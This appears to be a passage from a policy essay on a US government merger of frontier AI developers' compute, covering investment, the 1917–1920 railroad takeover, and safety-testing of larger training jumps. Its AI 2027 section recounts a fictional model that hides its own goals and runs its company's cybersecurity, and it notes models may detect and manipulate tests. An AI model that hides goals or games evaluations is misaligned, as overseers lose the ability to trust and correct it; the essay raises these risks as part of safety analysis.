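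Japan once paid for something closer to a single large machine without merging any companies. In December 1966 MITI started a five-year project to build a computer that would outperform IBM's System/360 by 1971, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). Of the 10 billion yen it invested, 1.5 billion went to a government laboratory and 8.5 billion to Hitachi, NEC and a software company. Hitachi got the contract for most of the main hardware. If the American government wanted one very large model, it could likewise pay the leading developer to train it. That would avoid the cost of a merger, but the run could use only the chips that the developer already had or that the government could get for it.

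## Private investment under the prospect of state control

A merged project would start with several times the leading developer's chips, but it would have to keep buying new ones. Private companies pay for almost all new chips today. If investors expect the state to take control, they may invest less, and the project's head start would shrink.

### Who pays for the chips

In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is about 3% of US GDP, almost four times Apollo's share at its peak. If three-quarters of it goes to the United States, a government that replaced only the American part would spend about 2.3% of GDP, nearly three times Apollo's share.

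The largest source of private investment is the profits of the big cloud companies. Capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, and in the third quarter Google, Meta and Amazon together spent more than they brought in, so they have begun to use savings and borrowed money.

The developers' own revenue pays for much less, though it is growing quickly. Anthropic had sales of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion a year earlier, and about half of that came in the third quarter (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). OpenAI has told investors that its revenue reached an annual rate of $50 billion (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter sales for a full year, the two companies' combined annual revenue would be about $118 billion, or 12% of the world's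 AI capital spending.

Selling shares fills part of the gap. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, and another $26 billion from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon (Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. It needs the money because it invested $16.4 billion in its AI division in the third quarter, more than twice the division's revenue (Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*).

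Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave rely more on debt than larger ones. They borrow to buy chips and repay the loans by renting the chips out, so they are vulnerable when lenders become cautious.

These sources depend on one another. Several of the companies that bought Anthropic's shares also sell it chips or cloud services, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That is about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its sales keep growing or investors continue to supply money, and a state that took over the company would have to honor the contracts or renegotiate them.

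### How slower growth uses up the gain

A short formula gives the time until a pooled project loses its lead in chips. Suppose the leading developer's stock would grow by a factor g every year without a merger. The merger multiplies that stock by k at once, but afterwards it grows only by a smaller factor h. After t years the project has k × h^t and the developer would have had g^t. These are equal when

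t = ln k ÷ (ln g − ln h)

With a pooling factor of 3.5 for the five developers, the lead lasts 1.25 ÷ (1.10 − 0.69) = 3.1 years if growth falls from threefold to twofold a year, and 1.8 years if it falls from fourfold to twofold. The last column of the table uses k = 2, roughly the gain for a project that can pre-train only on Nvidia's chips.

| Growth without a merger | Growth after a merger | Years until the lead is gone, k = 3.5 | Years until the lead is gone, k = 2 |
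|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 4x | 2x | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3x | 2.5x | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 3x | 2x | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 2.5x | 2x | 5.6 | 3.1 |

Investors would have to pull back sharply to cause the larger drops in growth. A stock of chips that triples in a year gains two new chips for each old one, and a stock that doubles gains one, so growth falls from threefold to twofold only if first-year purchases are halved. For growth to fall from fourfold to twofold, purchases must fall by two-thirds. If purchases fell by only a tenth, threefold growth would become 2.8-fold and the lead would take 18 years to disappear, far longer than anyone can sensibly project these trends.

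Compute growth would slow as soon as investors pulled back, which could be well before the merger. Suppose Congress debates a takeover for a year, and annual growth drops from fourfold to twofold during that year. The developers would then have half the chips they would otherwise have had. Pooling those chips would give the project only 1.75 times as many as the leading developer would have had without the slowdown, and that lead would disappear in ten months if growth stayed at twofold.

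The formula compares chips at a single moment, which makes the merger look slightly worse than it is. The project would also have done more total computing by then, and the leader would need longer to match that total. It would take 4.1 years if growth falls from threefold to twofold, and 2.6 years if it falls from fourfold to twofold.

Compute growth may also slow without a merger. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed the spare supply, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. It doubts this is possible unless AI speeds up the whole economy. If growth would have slowed to 2.5-fold a year anyway, and a merger cut it to twofold, the merged project would keep its lead for 5.6 years.

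### The American railroads, 1917 to 1920

The US government took over the railroads on December 28, 1917, and gave them back on March 1, 1920. It put the whole industry's equipment under one direction without buying the companies.

The railroads were short of capital before the government took control of them. Federal regulators had refused most of the freight rate increases the railroads asked for in the early 1910s, and by 1915 companies with about a sixth of the country's track were in receivership. The historian Albro Martin blamed the regulators for the decline in investment. Some of the bankrupt companies had also borrowed recklessly, so regulation probably wasn't the whole cause.

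In 1917 war traffic jammed the railroads to the eastern ports. The railroad companies tried to coordinate voluntarily, but an 1887 law barred them from pooling freight, and each still wanted traffic on its own line. President Wilson put the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the railroads. McAdoo sent freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track, made companies share cars and terminals, and cut duplicate passenger trains. The congestion eased during 1918. Those gains came from using existing equipment better, much as the gains from a pooled training run would.

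Congress guaranteed each railroad company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, about $900 million in total. Railroad share prices rose when investors learned that the government would pay. The government lost more than $1 billion in 26 months because it owed these payments even as wages and other costs rose faster than fares and freight rates.

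Railroad investment held up while the government was buying the equipment. In 1918 it ordered about 100,000 freight cars and 1,900 locomotives to standard designs and charged the railroad companies for them, though some complained that they hadn't wanted the equipment. In 1919 orders for freight cars fell to roughly a fifth of the previous year's. The war was over, and the government had little reason to buy equipment for railroads it was about to return. The companies didn't know on what terms they would get them back.

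The Transportation Act of 1920 settled the terms of the handover. It required regulators to set rates that would earn the railroads about 5.5 to 6% on their property, and it created a fund to lend them money. By 1923 the companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on track and equipment. This suggests that uncertainty about the handover hurt investment more than federal control itself did, although the end of the war and the large purchases of 1918 would have reduced orders anyway.

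A guarantee based on past income would not work for AI developers. Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 were 13 times what they were a year earlier, and its shareholders paid for profits they expect in the 2030s. A guarantee of its average income over the last three years would pay them almost nothing. Congress would have to agree on a value for future profits, and until it did, investors would face the same uncertainty as the railroad companies in 1919.

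A pause in buying would also do more harm with chips than with railroad cars. A railroad that bought no cars for a year still had a fleet that would last for decades, whereas chip stocks now triple or quadruple in a year. If state control lasted 26 months, as it did for the railroads, and cut annual growth from threefold to twofold, a merger's 3.5-fold lead would shrink to 1.5-fold by the end.

### How investors reacted in 2026

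No one has tried to nationalize an American AI developer, so investors have had only threats and proposals to react to, and they have reacted mildly.

The Pentagon came closest to coercion when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some in the industry took this as a warning about nationalization. Futurism reported that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, said companies that threatened office jobs and refused to help the military would bring nationalization on themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this didn't look very likely.

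Investors kept buying shares in Anthropic, which sold some in February at a valuation of $380 billion. At the end of its first day on the stock market in November, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised to employees and others. Its revenue grew so fast in between that any discount for political risk can't be seen in the price. Moreover, the Pentagon had threatened its business with the government, but nobody had threatened its ownership.

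In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares through a public wealth fund. The government would pay nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading laboratory to do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would (Tom's Hardware). The stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and OpenAI has since been seeking new money at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors seem either not to regard a 5% gift as a step toward losing the company or to expect growth to outweigh that risk.

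President Trump said in an interview published on October 1 that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked about nationalizing the frontier laboratories, he answered with a flat no (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). His administration already holds stakes in 41 companies and has committed roughly $10 billion to them, most of it to the chipmaker Intel (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). That total is about 1% of one year's AI capital spending, so the stakes have given the government some influence but hardly any role in paying for chips.

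Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax and put it in a fund, which his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes as a direct public ownership stake. An independent commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it judged harmful. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

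Economists have long argued that a truly one-time tax does little to discourage investment, because it falls on money already spent and spares later investment. But under this bill, any new company that reached the threshold would also have to pay, as Newsday (2026) reports. Someone who backed a small AI company would expect to lose half the stake if the company succeeded. The bill could also reduce investment before it passed. If investors gave it a 20% chance, the shares would be worth about 10% less to them. Companies would also have a reason to borrow rather than sell shares, since the tax takes stock and nothing from lenders. Critics quoted by The Center Square predicted that companies would move work abroad.

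Investors evidently thought state control was unlikely. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, the month Sanders introduced a bill that would probably cover the company. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto bills, so state control is probably still unlikely.

The sharpest fall in AI shares came after the midterm elections. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and Nvidia lost 9%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors feared that Democrats would restrict new data centers. Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds* lists among the reasons Sanders's call for a national moratorium and the election of a Texas governor who had pledged to stop approving data centers until new protections were in law. UBS analysts thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected for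 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

In October, after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, would-be buyers of its shares cut their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. After November 5 they cut them again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Over these few months, investors reacted more to the company's finances than to politics, and more to limits on building than to proposals about ownership. They may have reacted more to the limits only because they thought them more likely to happen.

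### Anthropic rents its rival's chips

Developers are already pooling some of their chips without the state. In the main example, Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the lease covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips using over 300 megawatts, while xAI carried on at Colossus 2. Anthropic was to get the chips within the month.

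Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic evil three months before the deal, but each side had a pressing reason to make it. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, so it had to limit customers' usage. SpaceX was about to list on the stock market and wanted a well-known customer for its new cloud business, according to analysts who spoke to Fortune (2026).

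SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1. It had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX found it easier to rent the data center out than to combine it with the others, even though it owned the sites, they were in the same metropolitan area, and their chips came mostly from one maker. A national project would have to connect many more sites from several owners.

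The deal has since grown. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at both sites. According to Anthropic's October filing, it will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, with a ceiling of $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compares the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and finds that either side can leave on 90 days' notice, but only after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

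The lease leaves the pooling factor at 3.5 on the end-of-2025 figures. Moving Colossus 1's 280,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic raises Anthropic's stock from 1.19 to 1.47 million, which is still below OpenAI's 1.74 million. If OpenAI had rented them instead, the factor would have dropped to 3.0. Pooling would add less each time the largest developer rents chips from a rival.

The market is likely to keep moving chips this way, since Epoch AI expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's growing revenue to buy them a larger share of the world's supply. But a developer that is still competing will want to keep enough chips to train its own models. xAI also rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, but it is training its next model, Grok 5, at the same site.

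### Whether a state customer would bring in more money

People who disagree about whether state control would scare off or attract capital mostly have different kinds of control in mind. Investors fear that the state will take their shares for less than they are worth, or give their companies orders that drive away customers. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both central management and state ownership, and notes that people call for such controls with every major new technology. However, a government promise to buy computing for ten years would remove some of the risk of building data centers, so investors would accept lower returns and lenders would charge less.

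A guaranteed buyer adds little incentive to invest at the moment, because sellers of computing capacity already have customers waiting. SpaceX's chief financial officer said in October that new capacity pays for itself in less than a year at current prices, and chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A guarantee would matter much more in a slump, especially to companies like CoreWeave, which must borrow to expand. A government project might also get permits that separate companies can't, and after November 5 that could be worth more to investors than a guaranteed price.

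Government promises also have limits, because American agencies can usually cancel a contract whenever it suits them and then owe the supplier only for completed work, not for expected profits. Congress can authorize longer commitments with cancellation payments, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for multiyear contracts implies, but a new Congress may not want to renew them.

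In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests a middle way in which the state takes a small, passive stake in AI companies. He argues that the stake could be "political insurance" for the companies because it might protect them from harsher measures later. He wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with few or no voting rights. He warns that a state that owns part of a company may hesitate to investigate it. Shareholders might like that protection, which is one reason a stake could attract investment, though mostly to the companies the state favored.

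A government that wanted only one large training run could rent the chips. The four developers other than OpenAI had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting all of them for 100 days would cost about $21 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or about $55 billion at the roughly $5.30 that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX per chip in June. Either amount is well under a quarter of one Apollo-sized annual budget. The firms would probably ask for more, since they would have to turn away their own customers for three months. But their shareholders would still own everything afterwards and would have little reason to stop investing.

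A forced merger is the arrangement most likely to cut growth by a third or more, because shareholders would lose their companies on terms Congress had not yet set. The size of the cut would depend on the price the government paid for the shares. If it paid what they were worth, Anthropic alone would cost more than $1 trillion, about as much as the world spends on AI chips and data centers in a year.

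## Larger jumps and shorter warning

Even if a pooled project kept its staff and investors, it would still carry a safety risk that grows with the size of its training run. Developers learn what a bigger model might do mostly by testing smaller ones, and jumping to a much larger run means skipping some of those tests.

The tests check for abilities such as helping people without expert training make biological weapons, or doing AI research without human help. Nobody can calculate from a training run's planned FLOP whether the model will have them, so developers look for early signs in each new model and try to add protections before the next one develops the abilities further.

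Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, and tests can detect the first warning signs at 25. The last model had 20 units and showed no signs. If the next one has four times as much, 80 units, the tests detect warning signs while the model is still safe. If it has ten times as much, 200 units, it passes both levels in a single run. Real developers don't know what either level is, so they have to test often.

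### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In its first safety policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures meant to contain it. A blog post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes the policy as requiring tests "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". Anthropic also had to test every three months to track gains from fine-tuning. Because the 4x rule counted effective compute, a better training method could trigger a test even if the developer used no more chips.

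Anthropic loosened the rule in 2024, saying it would "routinely" check whether effective compute had risen more than fourfold, or six months had passed, since the last full assessment. The post's writer thought this weaker because "routinely" sets no deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold figure, with six months' worth of fine-tuning as a second trigger.

Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days from the time it decides that one poses significantly greater risks. A large jump would probably trigger one of these analyses, but only after Anthropic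 had judged the model. The timing rules don't mention effective compute or require a test partway through a run.

### How many steps a pooled run would skip

A jump in compute spans ln(jump) ÷ ln 4 fourfold steps. A tenfold jump spans 1.7 steps. Pooling the five developers' chips would be a 3.5-fold jump, which spans 0.9 steps. Under the 2023 rule, a merger that added only chips would therefore have needed no more tests than an ordinary new model.

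A merger would probably change more than the number of chips. The middle case in the table assumes that the run uses the full 3.5-fold increase in chips, that shared methods make training 1.5 times as efficient, and that the project doubles the share of its chips used for the final run. The low case assumes that only Nvidia's chips are usable for pre-training, that shared methods make training 1.2 times as efficient, and that the share stays the same. The high case assumes that shared methods double efficiency and that the share triples. The last column uses the estimate that effective compute ordinarily grows 15-fold a year.

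| Case | Chips × methods × share | Jump in effective compute | Fourfold steps | Months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 × 1.2 × 1 | 2.4x | 0.6 | 4 |
| Chips alone | 3.5 × 1 × 1 | 3.5x | 0.9 | 6 |
| Middle | 3.5 × 1.5 × 2 | 10.5x | 1.7 | 10 |
| High | 3.5 × 2 × 3 | 21x | 2.2 | 13 |

A single firm could double the share of its compute used for one training run without a merger, and it could make a tenfold jump by putting all its chips into one run. A merged project could make such a jump with less sacrifice, because it would still have chips left for customers and experiments.

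The preparation time matters more than any of these factors. A joint run across several firms' sites might take nine to 18 months to set up. If the project trained no other large model for a year while it prepared, a year of ordinary growth would add to the merger's gain. In the middle case, the new model would have about 160 times the effective compute of the last one tested, more than three and a half steps. The project could avoid this jump by continuing to train models at single sites while it prepares.

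The closest clause in Anthropic's current policy would not cover such a jump. It treats a doubling of the pace of progress as one sign that AI has begun to automate AI research, but it applies only if automated research is a plausible cause, and it excludes faster progress that comes from more compute or more staff. Without those limits, a merger could qualify. The policy's example of normal progress is ninefold a year, threefold from compute and threefold from methods, so a doubled pace would be 81-fold. A merger in the middle case would exceed that, at about 94-fold (9 × 10.5), if the project completed the run within a year.

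### The consolidation in AI 2027

The most detailed public account of the US government pooling rival companies' chips is a work of fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain starts with 20% of the world's AI compute. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to take other companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, and it carries out a version of the plan that November.

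In one scenario, the government shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises 2.5-fold to 50%, which is about two-thirds of a fourfold step on a logarithmic scale. American companies hold 70% in total, but Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, assume that the other 20% is too scattered or too hard to secure to be pooled, or is in critical use. The rival firms' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the project.

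The factor of 2.5 is an assumption that depends on how large OpenBrain already is. OpenAI had about 11% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, so half of the world's chips would have been 4.6 times its stock.

The President pools the chips after the project has slowed down, to keep it from falling behind. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has developed goals of its own and has been hiding them. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its two-month lead over DeepCent as a result.

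In the scenario, the extra compute lets OpenBrain be more careful. Its researchers train many flawed models, find the faults by reading the models' written reasoning, and change the method until, in January 2028, they get a model they trust. By February its successor is better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Pooling also creates risks. China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, and a few of the people running the merged project daydream about taking over the world.

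The most dangerous jump in AI 2027 comes before the merger. Using only its own chips, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 doing research, and they make a year's progress in methods every week. Agent-4 is already running the company's cybersecurity by the time the safety team has a case against it. If the scenario is right, automated research could shorten the warning far more than a 2.5-fold increase in chips would.

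AI 2027 is a story, so it can't show that the events it describes would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a best guess, not a recommendation, and say that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower. They have since moved their forecasts later.

### Whether competition makes progress gradual

Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for expecting small steps in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone can build an AI that transforms the economy, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be worth a great deal of money, so if many firms are looking for profitable uses of AI, one of them will build and sell it. The same reasoning applies to the model before that. People would therefore see each level of ability in use before the next one arrived, although the steps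 could follow one another very fast.

Christiano expected sudden jumps mainly in fields where few people had been trying, because large gains can remain unused there. He also helped develop the testing rules. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its policy followed the spirit of a framework that he and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing.

If the argument is right, a merger weakens the incentive to advance in small steps. A project without American competitors, and perhaps without customers, has no commercial reason to build a slightly worse model first, though it might still do so for engineering reasons.

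Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has objected that the effects of intelligence may not grow smoothly. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and similar in design, yet only humans built cities and rockets. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilization, while AI firms are trying hard to make their models useful. I see no way to settle this from brains alone, since there is only one case.

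The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano's argument. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and no series of slightly weaker nuclear weapons came before it. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so there was little to sell before the bomb worked. The bomb was also built by a single secret state project, the kind of setting where Christiano's mechanism would be weakest.

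Competing AI firms don't always do the largest training runs they could. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI never did the tenfold larger run that its own chips would have allowed. The firms had good commercial reasons to use their chips in other ways, but a state project with different priorities could combine that unused increase in scale with the increase from pooling.

Even gradual progress may not give enough warning. At 15-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes only about six months, and firms can keep their newest models private for part of that time.

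### How well smaller models have predicted larger ones

A model's prediction error is easy to forecast, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's across more than six fourfold increases in training compute. The model's capabilities are what matter for safety, and they are harder to forecast.

The one well-documented tenfold jump in training compute, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, brought no unpleasant surprise, since scores were at or above the trend from smaller models. But OpenAI did relatively little reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5, so this result is weak evidence about a jump of the same size with the methods of 2026.

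The best example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Extending the trend from Anthropic's earlier models would have predicted only about a quarter to a half of the progress that Anthropic measured. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to its researchers, so a surprise this large may not require a huge increase in chips, and a merger that combined several firms' secret methods might also produce one. Claude Opus 4.7 fit the earlier trend, so the trend was still useful for some models.

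These are overall scores, and nobody has published a comparable record for dangerous abilities. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If that happens, finding no danger in a smaller model will be weaker evidence about the next one, even if that model is only slightly larger.

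### Scaling in stages

A single project could choose to go slowly. Berg and Ho expect any project to train smaller models first to check its methods, and the project could also give those models to the safety testers.

The project could also test the large model while it trains. In the earlier example, a 100-day run that ends at 200 units adds two units a day. It reaches 80 units, four times the last tested model, on day 40, and the dangerous level on day 50. If two weeks of tests begin on day 40 and training continues, the results arrive on day 54, four days too late. The project would have to pause training until it had the results. Leaving two million H100-equivalents idle for two weeks would cost about $1.3 billion at $2 per chip-hour, but the project could use most of them for experiments.

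Partly trained models also look weaker than they are, because they haven't yet had post-training, which teaches them to solve problems. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting any ability that extra training could bring out for less than 1% of the total training cost. Post-training now takes a much larger share of the cost, so testers would have to spend much more on each partly trained model to see what the finished model could do.

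A merged project could pause more easily than a private firm can. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it has a significant lead. A project that had absorbed its American rivals would more often have such a lead. Davidson and Hadshar add that a bigger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause. But they also think a government that had merged the firms to beat China might find it politically hard to explain a pause.

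### Fewer outside testers

The firms now check one another to some extent. Davidson and Hadshar point out that competitors have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes their own firm look more responsible. A single project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose a problem.

The government would also lose some of its independence as a tester. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials also wanted the government to get new models first, but without the power to block their release. Under a merger, officials would test a model that their own government had ordered, and might face pressure to approve it.

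Private firms' openness has limits too. Anthropic must submit a risk report to outside reviewers only when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

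A laboratory can also keep its work secret without a merger. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is still a private company when it restricts knowledge of its best model to a small group. It had promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its models before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute never sees the models OpenBrain keeps for internal use. New security clearances push out some foreigners, and the company sidelines or fires staff who sympathize with AI safety because they might talk to the press. The public learns of the danger only through a leak.

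After the leak, OpenBrain vets several dozen outside safety researchers and brings them in, which multiplies its expertise fivefold. A real project could do the same, but it would have to start vetting early. With an eight-month wait for top-secret clearance, reviewers who applied on the day a 100-day training run began would be cleared about five months after it ended.
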